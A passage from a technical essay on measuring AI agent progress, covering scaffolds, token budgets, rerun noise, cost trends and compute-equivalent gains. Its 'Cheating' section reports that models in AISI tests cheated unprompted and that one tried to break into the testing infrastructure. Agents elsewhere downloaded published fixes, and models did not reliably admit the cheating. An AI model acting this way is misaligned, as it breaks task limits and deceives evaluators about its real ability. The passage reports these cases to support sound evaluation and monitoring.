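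METR's existing scaffold was ReAct for Opus 4.5 and Triframe for GPT-5. In Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice before each action, several others propose actions, and several more rate the proposals. Codex is a simple loop with a better tool for editing files. Claude Code is also a loop, but its main agent can start helpers to search the code or plan. Both products have much longer prompts than METR's scaffolds, and their developers tuned them for their own models.

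Neither Claude Code nor Codex outperformed the scaffold it was compared with. Claude Code gave Opus 4.5 a longer time horizon than ReAct in 50.7% of bootstrap samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. The Codex result leans towards Triframe, but the difference is only about one standard error, so it could easily be chance. METR had also seen no major improvement in earlier trials with other Anthropic and OpenAI models.

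METR read the transcripts of tasks where the commercial products did much worse than its own scaffolds, looking for technical faults. The scoring code had rejected some correct answers because they contained spaces or line breaks, so METR rescored them. Any bias in this search favoured the commercial products, because METR was looking for faults that had hurt them. METR also gave Claude Code four times as many tokens, which hardly changed the result.

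Some of the failures show why a polished product might not help in a test like this. GPT-5 in Codex often ended with an offer to do more work, as if a user were there to reply. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code sometimes finished every step of a plan and submitted a poor solution instead of starting again. People using these products can normally step in when that happens, but METR's agents work alone.

The test covered only one product for each of two models, and METR thinks that a version of GPT-5 trained specifically for Codex might do better with it. A non-significant difference does not show that two scaffolds are equal. If an agent's chance of success fell from 50% to 35% with each doubling of task length, a scaffold that raised success by 10 points near the middle of the range would make the time horizon about 1.6 times as long. A noisy test could miss a gain of that size, which would matter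 to a forecaster.

### Why both results can hold

Starace reported the difference between the best and worst of three scaffolds. METR compared each commercial product with whichever of its own two scaffolds had looked better for that model in preliminary measurements. These comparisons would give different answers even on the same data. Without ReAct, the two remaining scaffolds in the GAIA results for Opus score 84% and 82%, and the experiment looks much like METR's.

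ReAct was the worst scaffold for Opus 4.7 on GAIA but as good as Claude Code for Opus 4.5 in METR's test. The results can differ this much because "ReAct" refers to a kind of loop, and the tools and prompt used with it can vary widely. GAIA questions often require finding something on the web, so an awkward browser lowers scores a lot. METR's tasks are mostly software work, and a terminal gives a model most of what it needs for that.

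Both results therefore fit the idea that replacing a bad or badly matched scaffold with a decent one can add a lot, while replacing one decent scaffold with another usually adds little. Liu and Han provide the best test of the second claim. They ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model only a command line, and repeated many of the runs unchanged.

On the 45 hardest problems in SWE-bench Verified, switching scaffolds changed the outcome of 13% of tasks in the median comparison, and so did rerunning the same scaffold. Each scaffold scored highest with two of the seven models, and the remaining model was a tie. On a larger set of about 445 problems, the average difference between Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent across four models was 0.2 points, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to 1.2.

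Some pairs of model and scaffold were exceptions. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode trailed the other two scaffolds by 8 to 9 points on the larger set. Some of the model's responses reached the output limit, and OpenCode, unlike the others, did not let the model continue. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hardest problems, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points over two runs. A comparison of scaffolds on one model is therefore poor evidence of how they would compare on another.

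Smaller studies mostly agree. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, tested two models in three scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks and found differences of 0 to 8 points, nearly all within the range of chance. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) compared scaffolds for three models on AI research tasks. Each model's best score from three attempts changed by at most 0.035 between scaffolds, and the models stayed in the same order. In *SciWorkBench* (2026), which covers scientific work, whether Claude Code or Codex did better depended on the model and the field.

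The evidence is mixed on whether stronger models are less sensitive to the scaffold. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of published results, reports that scores on software repair ranged across scaffolds from 23.2% to 38.8% for GPT-4o, but only from 73.2% to 77.6% for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. The Claude range also includes a change of model, which should widen it. However, the scores come from different sources and test conditions. In Liu and Han's tests, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 to 38 of the 45 hardest problems in every scaffold, but the next strongest model had the 14-point difference.

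### Leaderboard ranges and the case for disclosure

Public leaderboards show larger differences than most of these experiments. Zhang and colleagues collected several examples. On SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in the benchmark's standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code, a difference of 9.5 points. The top six models in the standard scaffold were only 4.9 points apart. Adding one search tool raised scores by about two points, enough to reverse the order of MiniMax 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6.

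The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports even wider gaps between scaffolds on a small subset of SWE-bench Verified. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-Agent, a scaffold built for repairing software, and 34% in the leaderboard's general-purpose scaffold. GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%, respectively, and o4-mini's scores differed by nearly 48 points. Here too, most of the gap probably reflects a poor match between the general-purpose scaffold and the task, so these results don't show that a typical new scaffold adds 30 points to a trend.

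Leaderboard entries also differ in more than the scaffold, because different teams built and tuned them. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran their own experiment, testing three models in three scaffolds on 100 problems from SWE-bench Verified, with two runs of each combination. The minimal scaffold had no retries, self-checks or way to compress a long conversation. The second added compression and retries, and the third added self-checks and the ability to return to an earlier state.

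| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

Switching from the minimal to the full scaffold added 8.5 to 13 points, while models using the same scaffold differed by at most 5 points. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the scaffold often matters more than the model for long tasks and models of similar ability. The condition about similar ability matters because they picked three models that were close together on a coding leaderboard and three scaffolds that they had designed to differ, so the comparison was bound to favour the scaffold.

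They also report that the ranking of two models reversed in six of nine comparisons between scaffolds. Random rankings would reverse four or five times on average, so six is weak evidence that particular models suit particular scaffolds. According to Liu and Han, even a test with 445 problems detects a true difference of five points only about four times in five. With 100 problems, most of the differences between these models are too small to establish an order.

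Scaffolds should be disclosed because changing the scaffold can sometimes move a score by more than the differences people want to interpret, and readers can't tell from the score alone whether this has happened. This is true even if the model matters more than the scaffold. Zhang and colleagues argue that a comparison between models is valid only if the scaffold is disclosed and the testers either keep it the same for every model or vary it systematically. They propose that every submitted score come with a "Harness Card" covering the execution environment, tools, handling of context, retry rules, logging, checks on the work, and permissions.

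One objection is that better models will soon manage their own memory and mistakes, making scaffolds unimportant. Zhang and colleagues reply that developers have so far redesigned scaffolds rather than removed them as models improved. This shows that companies still find scaffolds useful, but not that scaffolds still raise scores. Liu and Han cite a study of 35 successive releases of one scaffold that found no significant gain on a fixed model, although token use nearly doubled.

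Another objection is that everyone could use one standard scaffold. Zhang and colleagues accept that this is a valid way to compare models, but point out that it hides progress in scaffolding. A third objection is that separating the model from the scaffold is artificial. That is reasonable for a buyer, but anyone who labels the points on a chart with model names is making a claim about models.

Disclosure has to include the exact version of the scaffold. Popular scaffolds get more than two releases a day, according to Liu and Han, so "tested in Claude Code" does not identify what the testers ran. Some companies will not want to reveal how a commercial product works, but they can still give its version, settings, tools and limits. Even these details would help someone trying to explain a trend see which points need retesting.

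### Checking for broken tools

A scaffold with a broken tool gets a low score that looks like a lack of ability. Liu and Han describe a scaffold that scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter connecting it to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full adapter. In their own experiment, OpenCode's search tool tried to download a program on first use. The download failed because they had cut off internet access, so they installed the program in advance.

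Testers can start with METR's method by listing the tasks that a model solves in one scaffold but fails in the other, and reading those transcripts first. They should do this in both directions, because fixing faults in only one scaffold biases the comparison in its favour. They should also count how many runs in each scaffold ended in an error, a timeout or a length limit rather than a wrong answer. If one scaffold has many more errors from outside the agent, they should report the results both with those runs counted as failures and with them left out, as Starace did.

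The scoring program needs a check as well. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) tested scorers by submitting answers they had prepared. One test used ComtradeBench, a benchmark some of them had helped to build, in which agents collect trade records from an unreliable data service. Correct records scored 0.987 out of 1, and so did records with the right format but invented contents. An empty submission scored 0.648. Anyone can run this check before spending money on models.

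The researchers also found that this benchmark's normal scaffold handled retries, duplicate records and the final submission by itself, leaving the model almost nothing to decide. Two leading models averaged 97.5 points out of 100, and a script with no language model got 96.8, so a rise in this score would be weak evidence that models had improved. When the researchers made the models do this work and compared the results with the true records, average scores ranged from 0 to 0.974.

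### Chance variation between identical runs

The same researchers also tested three models in all four scaffolds supplied with τ-bench (tau-bench), a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers. Each combination of model and scaffold attempted the same 15 retail tasks once. The largest difference between scaffolds was for GPT-4o, which scored 0.667 in one and 0.400 in another.

They then reran one combination, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the tool-calling scaffold, with identical settings, and the score rose from 0.733 to 0.867. Two of the 15 tasks went from failure to success, and the other 13 had the same outcome. The difference of 0.133 between the two runs is half of the largest difference between scaffolds.

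The scaffold results still have some value because ReAct was the worst scaffold for all three models, a pattern less likely to be chance than any single difference. But none of the differences between a model's best and worst scaffolds was statistically significant, and Zhang, Motaali and colleagues present them only as estimates.

A rerun is the easiest way to guard against this mistake. It is most useful when testers compare results on individual tasks as well as total scores, because two runs can have the same score while solving different problems. If the tasks that only one scaffold solves change on a rerun, as Liu and Han found on their hardest problems, the scaffold probably has no special strength on those tasks.

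### Cheating

Agents can also get high scores by cheating. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, defines cheating as reaching a goal through an action outside the task's scope or against its rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* covers tests in which models try to find a hidden string of characters by hacking into a simulated system. Every model tested tried to cheat at least some of the time, without being prompted to.

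Some models searched the internet for solutions. Others attacked systems that were not the target, including the one they were running on, or probed the testing software for the answer. In one test that a configuration mistake had made impossible, a model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing infrastructure. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage.

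AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more or less often. This is mildly reassuring, since it gives no reason to think that cheating inflates later points in a trend more than earlier ones. But the finding covers only attempts to cheat in one kind of test, and stronger models may succeed more often or be harder to catch. AISI reports that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

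Cheating can also distort a comparison between scaffolds, because one scaffold may make it easier to cheat than another. When Liu and Han first ran their experiment with internet access, 71% of the runs with DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the fix that the software's developers had published online. Liu and Han discarded those runs and blocked all network access except the connection to the model. If only one of their scaffolds had included a web tool, the downloads could have been mistaken for a large scaffold effect.

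Testers cannot block the network for a benchmark like GAIA, because its tasks require finding information online. Its validation answers are public, so testers have to inspect what the agents did. Asking the model whether it cheated is not enough, since the models AISI tested did not reliably admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating either, and some models considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead.

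To find cheating, AISI uses another language model to search the full record of each run, and people review transcripts by hand. AISI repeatedly refined this monitor to reduce false alarms, and tested it on known cases of cheating to estimate how many it misses. METR used a similar combination of automated and manual review in its comparison of scaffolds. The monitor's count of cheating cases is still a lower bound, and AISI can say only that, to its knowledge, no undetected cheating affected its published results.

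Testers should not count a successful cheat as a success. But marking it as a failure may understate the model's ability, because the model might have solved the task legitimately without the shortcut. The best fix is to close the shortcut and rerun the task in every scaffold. Rerunning only the scaffold where the cheat occurred would give that scaffold an extra attempt.

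## Accounting for the compute spent at test time

Even when the model, scaffold and tools stay the same, an agent's score depends on how long the testers let it work. If they stop it after two million tokens, a task it would have finished after three million counts as a failure.

### Drawing the curve

Testers can measure scores at many budgets from a single set of runs. They run each task with one large token limit, note how many tokens the agent had used when it first gave a correct answer, and count the run as a failure at every smaller budget. Suppose four runs each have a limit of 10 million tokens. Three succeed, after 0.5, 2 and 9 million tokens, and the fourth never does. The score is then 25% at 1 million tokens, 50% at 5 million and 75% at 10 million. To plot scores against dollars instead, testers price the tokens and add other costs, such as those of any experiments the agent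 runs.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at AISI, 2026) used this method to draw curves for seven benchmarks. The method is less reliable for small budgets. A person with a day to finish a job plans differently from a person with a week, and the same may be true of agents. Cutting a long run short may therefore understate what the agent would have scored had it known its budget was small. METR (2026) recommends telling agents their budget and how they will be scored, but says it is unclear how much difference this makes.

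The shape of the curve also depends on when a run counts as finished. METR counts every unfinished run as a failure, and some of its curves jump just before the limit because the agent gets a reminder to submit when its tokens are running low. Toby Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025) points out that these models must have been making progress before the jump, even though the curve was flat.

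### Checking whether the budget cut the score short

McFadyen and colleagues measure how fast the score is still rising at the limit:

g = (y(B) − y(B/2)) / log₁₀ 2

Here y(B) is the score at the full budget and y(B/2) is the score at half the budget, so g is in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. They call the remaining growth weak if g is below 1, meaning the last doubling of the budget added less than 0.3 points.

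This test is strict for a small benchmark. The problem set from FrontierMath, a benchmark of expert-level mathematics, has only 12 tasks, each run five times per curve. A single success in the second half of the budget adds 1.7 points, which makes g about 5.5. The bootstrap over tasks described earlier would show how uncertain that value is.

It also helps to look at how the failed runs ended. On three of the benchmarks, including FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro, at least 92% of unsolved runs stopped because the model kept giving essentially the same answer, so more tokens would probably not have solved many of them. On Terminal-Bench, 39% of unsuccessful runs ran out of tokens, even though the model was told whether each answer was right. A time limit or a cap on the number of steps can also flatten the curve, so testers should check for those before concluding that the model has reached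 its ceiling.

The most direct check is to rerun the evaluation with a larger budget, as METR did when its curve for Claude Code had not clearly levelled off.

### Equal tokens, equal cost or the plateau

Comparing two models at a single budget can rank them in the wrong order. On a METR chart that Ord discusses, OpenAI's o1 did better at small token budgets than its successors o3 and GPT-5. The trend across these models would therefore show a decline if measured at a small budget and progress if measured at a large one.

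Anyone charting one number per model has to decide what to hold equal across models. The simplest choice is to give each model the same number of tokens, which price changes do not affect. But a token from a large model takes more computation than a token from a small one, and technical details can change the count. When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in late 2025, the programming interface could not return several responses to one request, so the scaffold used more tokens per action. METR raised the token limit to 32 million to compensate, and warned against comparing token counts directly between models.

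Comparing models at equal cost is useful to buyers, but it is a poor way to measure how much the models themselves have improved over several years. The same dollars buy more computation as hardware and serving software improve, and prices also depend on how much profit each company wants to make.

Comparing models at their plateaus, as METR aims to do in its time horizon estimates, comes closest to measuring the capability ceiling that a risk assessor wants to know. However, this comparison ignores cost, so a higher plateau may come with much higher spending. It also can't be made if performance keeps rising with compute and never levels off.

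A different approach is to fix the score and compare how much compute each model uses to reach it. This measures efficiency well, but gives no figure for a model that cannot reach the score with any amount of compute.

To measure trends, McFadyen and colleagues recommend testing all models under the same rules across the same wide range of budgets. In practice, this means publishing the curves of score against budget, or at least the scores at one small and one large budget. If the gap between two models is the same at both budgets, the choice of budget matters little. If the gap widens, the measured rate of progress depends on the budget, which a single trend line doesn't show.

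### Twenty attempts at a 5% chance

Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt. Its chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If a perfect checker stops the agent at its first correct answer, the agent will make an average of about 13 attempts out of the 20 allowed. If each attempt costs $1, the expected cost of a correct answer is $1 / 0.05, or $20. METR calls this measure cost-of-pass in its review of metrics.

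Without a checker, the agent has 20 answers and no way to tell which is right. Picking one at random gives the same 5% chance as before.

Real checkers fall in between. Say one accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, and the agent submits the first answer it accepts. Correct answers are so rare that only 32% of accepted answers are right. The chance of success after 20 attempts is about 31%, and unlimited attempts could not raise it above 32%. METR's review cites a similar result from experiments by Brown and colleagues in 2024. The share of problems with at least one correct answer kept growing as the number of samples increased ten-thousandfold, but without an automatic checker, common ways of choosing an answer stopped improving after several hundred samples.

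McFadyen and colleagues measured how much a checker adds by letting models submit up to 999 answers per run. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many academic fields, repeated submission raised scores by 25 points when the models learned whether each answer was right, and by 9 points when they did not. Even the 9-point gain reflects lenient scoring, which counted a run as solved if any of its answers was correct. Counting only the first or last answer lowered the solve rate on most benchmarks. The larger kind of gain may be available in real use for software, where an agent can often run tests, but it usually isn't for open questions in medicine or history.

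The independence assumption also tends to fail. An agent that retries within one run can see its earlier answers and often returns to them, which is why so many unsolved runs ended in repetition. Starting each attempt afresh avoids this. Even then, the 5% must be the chance of success on one particular task, because an average over easy and hard tasks would overstate the gain from more attempts, as in the earlier Codex example.

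### What larger budgets have added

McFadyen and colleagues tested six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five of their seven benchmarks. All used the same simple scaffold, which summarised older material when a run got too long for the model's context window. The table shows the average gain from raising the budget from the usual published level to the tested one. The last two columns compare using the whole tested budget for one run with splitting it equally among ten runs.

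| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Tested budget (tokens) | Gain (points) | Solved, one long run (%) | Solved, ten short runs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 62.5 | 65.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 41.7 | 60.6 |
| Terminal-Bench | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 65.7 | 72.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 67.3 | 70.1 |
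| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 50.1 | 78.4 |

The gains on the two software benchmarks are small because the usual budgets are already large, not because tokens hardly matter there. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the same two benchmarks by about 25%. By contrast, on HealthBench, which tests medical advice, every model levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens.

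On average, ten short runs beat one long run on every benchmark, but these are pass@10 scores, which assume a perfect checker. The advantage was generally smaller for newer models, and some of them did worse on FrontierMath when the budget was split across ten runs. Newer models seem to make better use of one long run, which a small limit would cut short.

McFadyen and colleagues also compared results task by task to see where progress between model generations came from. Newer models solved more tasks on all six benchmarks in this analysis and solved them more reliably on five, but used fewer tokens per solved task on only four. Most of the improvement therefore came from doing more with a large budget, so a trend measured at a small budget could miss much of it.

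The effect is strongest in cybersecurity. In March 2026, AISI found that each doubling of the token budget raised success by about the same number of points, although its samples were too small to determine the exact rates. Its later analysis found that about 8% of its narrower hacking tasks took at least 10 million tokens to solve. The number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in line with the time a skilled person needs, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first, and those tasks matter most for a time horizon.

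AISI estimated cyber time horizons, meaning the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, at two token budgets. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the horizon of the best current models from about 2 hours to about 14. It also made the trend among models released over the previous year about 60% steeper, so a horizon that appeared to double every five months at the small budget would double about every three months at the large one.

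The 60% figure is less certain than the direction of the effect. In May 2026, AISI reported that the longest task in this set takes a person 12 hours, so a 14-hour horizon is longer than any task in it. The two strongest models were already solving nearly all of the longest tasks with 2.5 million tokens. With so few failures, the estimate depends heavily on the shape of the fitted curve.

Results on METR's software tasks have depended less on the token budget. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gained only modestly beyond 5 million tokens, although it could use 32 million. METR's trend up to that model would probably have looked much the same with larger budgets. This may not hold for longer jobs. AISI cites a recent model that used up to a billion tokens and made progress that earlier models could not on MirrorCode, a benchmark in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch.

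### Did longer time horizons come from higher running costs?

When every model is run to its plateau, the cost of reaching that plateau also matters. Ord notes that the number of tokens models generate per task grew about 100,000-fold over seven years. If spending has grown faster than the time horizon, the trend shows what is possible at any price but is less informative about what people can afford.

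Ord asked METR for its spending data. METR replied that its total spending would not answer the question, because it runs some models far past the point where they stop improving. Ord instead used a METR chart of time horizon against spending per task, and divided the spending by the horizon. An agent that reaches a two-hour horizon at $20 per task has an "hourly" cost of $10, meaning $10 per hour of human work.

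At the cheapest point on each curve, the cost ranged from $0.40 an hour for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for o3, compared with $120 for a human engineer. Near the plateau, it rose to $13 for Grok 4 and $350 for o3. Models with longer horizons tended to cost more per hour. Ord calls this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially, and that unsustainable growth in spending accounts for part of METR's trend.

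Ord notes that the chart covers few models and that the costs for OpenAI's reasoning models, which were among the highest, were estimates based on o1. Ord also did not plot hourly cost against release date, which would have been the most direct test.

Dividing the spending by the horizon probably also overstates the hourly cost. The spending on METR's chart is a per-task limit that is the same for tasks of every length. Suppose an agent typically spends $2 on a two-hour task and $20 on an eight-hour one. Raising the limit to $20 lets it finish some eight-hour tasks, and those successes might lift its fitted horizon to two hours. Ord's method would then divide $20 by two hours to get $10 an hour, although the agent typically spends $1 an hour on two-hour tasks.

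Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separately objects that longer tasks naturally take more work, for people as well as for AI. If an agent's horizon grows from one hour to four while its cost per task grows from $5 to $20, it still costs $5 an hour, and the same kind of progress could continue without making AI less competitive with human labour. Progress is unsustainable only if it relies on raising AI's cost relative to the human cost. Redwood Research suspects that most progress in 2025 was sustainable, with exceptions such as the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but its charts use invented data, so this is an informed guess.

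METR has since compared agent and human costs directly on one task. Its "expenditure horizon" is the largest budget at which an agent achieves at least as much as a person with the same money. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* (2026), METR applied it to a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Human contributors spent roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, a figure METR calls very uncertain. The agents' expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while the newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 gained about 1% and 1.5%.

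This supports Ord's point that agents reach diminishing returns sooner than people do. It doesn't support the claim that newer models are worse value, since the older ones achieved nothing at any price. There is good evidence that spending per task has risen, but only weak evidence that it has risen faster than task length. A better test would take each model's runs on tasks close to its time horizon, divide their cost by the human cost of the same tasks, and plot the ratio against release date.

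### The falling cost of a given score

Ord's comparison covers models that were among the best when they came out. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replied that the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls quickly afterwards. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Token use fell almost ninefold, but cost fell only about threefold because the newer model's tokens were more expensive. The same improvement would therefore look quite different if models were compared at equal tokens rather than at equal cost.

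Epoch AI published a more systematic estimate in September. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. For example, the cost of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond fell from about 30 cents per question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in less than 18 months.

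The rate of decline varies with subject and time. Costs fell 7- to 10-fold a year for games and 16- to 19-fold for mathematics. The decline was fastest just after a model first reached a score, at 75-fold a year, and slowed to 4.7-fold two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new level of performance until competitors catch up. Epoch AI earlier estimated declines of 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the score.

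These figures may overstate the fall in the cost of useful work. Many cheap models learn by imitating larger ones, and Epoch AI notes that such models tend to do better on benchmarks than their general ability would suggest.

The cost of reaching a given score can fall even as costs at the frontier rise. A task that costs $1,000 when a model first manages it would cost about $77 a year later at the average rate of decline, while a harder task might cost $3,000 with the newest models. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also finds that a fixed level of performance gets much cheaper while the best performance keeps getting more expensive. High costs at the frontier are therefore more likely to delay widespread use of an ability than to prevent it.

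The 13-fold figure, however, combines cheaper hardware and more efficient software with better models that need fewer tokens or less computation per token. An analyst who used it to adjust old budgets for falling prices, and then credited the remaining rise in scores to the model, would understate the model's improvement, because the adjustment would already have removed part of it.

### Compute-equivalent gain

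Extra test-time compute, better prompts and new tools improve different benchmarks by different amounts, which makes them hard to compare. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, the extra training compute that would have produced the same improvement. The calculation has four steps:

1. Measure the score of a model trained with compute C, without the enhancement.
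2. Measure the score of the same model with the enhancement.
3. Estimate the training compute C′ that a model without the enhancement would need to match the second score.
4. Divide C′ by C to get the compute-equivalent gain.

Suppose a model scores 40% alone and 52% with a search tool. If a model from the same family needs nine times as much training compute to score 52% without the tool, the tool's compute-equivalent gain is 9.

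Davidson and colleagues searched published results, rather than running their own experiments, for cases where an enhanced model beat a larger model without the enhancement. Each case gives a lower bound on the gain. Toolformer, a small model trained to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine, beat GPT-3 on several tests. GPT-3 was trained with about 20 times as much compute, so the gain was more than 20-fold. The table gives some of the other estimates.

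| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost per use, as a multiple of the original |
|---|---|---|
| Solved examples in the prompt | over 26 on one language benchmark, less on others | 5 to 50 |
| Asking the model to reason step by step | over 9 on many benchmarks | 10 |
| An agent that searches over possible solutions | over 10 on a coding benchmark | about 80 |
| A second model that picks the best of 100 answers | over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | 200 |

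Most of the enhancements in the study had a gain above 5, and some were above 20. Epoch AI, which collaborated on the study, puts the typical range at 5 to 30. Any extra training usually cost less than 1% of the original training run. But several of the largest gains required far more computation per task, so they are partly due to test-time compute.

The estimates depend on some strong assumptions. One is that both models use their training compute as efficiently as possible. If GPT-3 was trained inefficiently, a well-trained model could have matched Toolformer with less than 20 times the compute, and the lower bound would be too high. Another is that the extra training would use general data, since a little training on the benchmark's own subject might close the gap. Each gain also applies only to a particular benchmark and model size. InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained to follow instructions,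 had a gain above 3,900 on instruction-following and none on many language benchmarks. Step-by-step reasoning typically helps larger models more.

For these reasons, the 2023 figures should not be multiplied together or applied to current models. Developers now train reasoning models to work through problems step by step without being asked, so much of what was once a gain from prompting has become part of the model. Adding the old estimate to a newer model's score would count that gain twice.

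Ord later tried to estimate a related exchange rate, between reinforcement learning and test-time compute, using charts that OpenAI published with o1. According to Epoch AI, 100 times as much test-time compute raised o1's score on AIME from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in reinforcement learning raised the score only from about 33% to 66%. Ord treated the second slope as half the first and concluded that matching a hundredfold increase in test-time compute would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning.

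That number is uncertain. Calculating the ratio of the slopes from the given scores, instead of rounding it to one half, yields about 4,000. The charts have few points and no numbers on their compute axes, and Epoch AI notes that one method of reinforcement learning had more than twice the slope of another on comparable tests. The exchange rate describes one company's training methods in 2024, and better methods have probably changed it since.

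## Retesting old models and holding one scaffold fixed over time

Comparing scaffolds or budgets on today's models shows how much those inputs add now. To find out how much they added to a rise in performance over several years, testers have to hold something fixed across those years, either by retesting old models or by using the same scaffold throughout.

In a retest, researchers apply methods developed after an old model's release without changing its weights, so any gain comes from outside the model. They can also build a reference series by running each new model in the same scaffold, where any gain comes from the model itself.

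*StarHarness* (2026) has data for both. Its researchers used GPT-5.4 in an automated search for a better scaffold for business and IT tasks, then froze the result and tried it with other models. These are the scores on ITBench, a test of IT operations, in percent:

| Model | Baseline | New scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 40.0 | 75.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 50.8 | 78.7 |

Retesting GPT-5.4 shows a 35-point gain from the scaffold, and a reference series in the baseline setup shows a 10.8-point gain from the model. These gains add up to 45.8 points, but the score rises only 38.7 points from the old model and scaffold to the new ones, because the new model and the new scaffold fix some of the same failures. Dividing that overlap between the model and the scaffold is a separate statistical problem.

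### What each design needs

Both designs need a stable task set. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that GPT-4o, using the same scaffold in both tests, solved 16% of the original SWE-bench but 33.2% of the Verified version, which leaves out problems that reviewers found unclear or unfairly graded.

A retest also needs the old weights. Anyone can archive an open-weight model, but testers of a commercial model depend on the developer to keep the exact version available. Starace could pin Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 to dated versions, and the newer Anthropic names each refer to one fixed version. The Gemini preview had no such guarantee, so a later test under the same name might reach a different model.

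The old model also has to be run without the new methods. In *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026), GLM 5.3 scored 0.488 on held-out planning tasks in an improved scaffold, 0.037 more than Kimi K3 in the same scaffold. Nobody had run GLM 5.3 without the scaffold, so the experiment compares the two models but doesn't measure how much the scaffold changed GLM 5.3's score. An old published score is a poor substitute for a fresh baseline because identical reruns can differ by several points.

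A reference series needs a scaffold simple enough to suit many models, with fixed tools and limits and a record of every change. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page documents one, a plain loop with a command line and file-editing tools. Epoch AI chose these tools partly because they have public specifications and have barely changed over several generations of coding models. Each model gets up to 2 million tokens, not counting text reread from a cache.

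In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded the scaffold, the test environments and the token limits together. It retested key models, and their scores rose significantly. Its chart now shows only results from the new version by default. If Epoch AI had added the new scores to the old trend line, the upgrade would have looked like sudden progress in the models.

### Early jumps in fixed models

The best-known early jump came from adding one sentence to the prompt. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima (2022) put "Let's think step by step" before each answer from text-davinci-002, a model in the GPT-3 family. The model's score rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, which has harder ones. Google's PaLM gained by similar amounts.

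GPT-4's scores on SWE-bench Lite, an easier subset of SWE-bench, also rose with better scaffolds. According to OpenAI, by August 2024 they ranged from 2.7% with an early scaffold, which retrieved relevant text for the prompt, to 28.3% with one called CodeR. The higher figure is the best of many leaderboard entries, so it includes a search effect, but that could hardly account for a tenfold rise. OpenAI concluded that developers need to keep evaluating a model for dangerous capabilities after training ends, because outsiders may build better scaffolds for it.

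METR ran a more controlled comparison in 2024. It put three versions of GPT-4 in the same basic scaffold: the raw pretrained model, the first release from March 2023 and the update from that June. It then kept the June version and improved the scaffold in stages. The final scaffold had better prompts and more tools. At each step, it generated eight possible actions and took the one that a second model rated highest. METR had trained that second model on 8,947 human ratings of actions.

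The test had 195 tasks, including programming, repairing servers and answering research questions. OpenAI's post-training raised the success rate from about 5% to about 30%. METR's own work raised it to 38%, but this further gain was not statistically significant. OpenAI's post-training helped about as much as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best scaffold.

OpenAI's share of the gain therefore counts as a change in the model, and only METR's 8 points count as elicitation. A chart that labelled every version "GPT-4" would hide the change in the model.

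The ranking of the two shares is more certain than their sizes. METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, and better prompts might have reduced OpenAI's share. METR could also fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public service, and full access to the weights might have increased METR's share.

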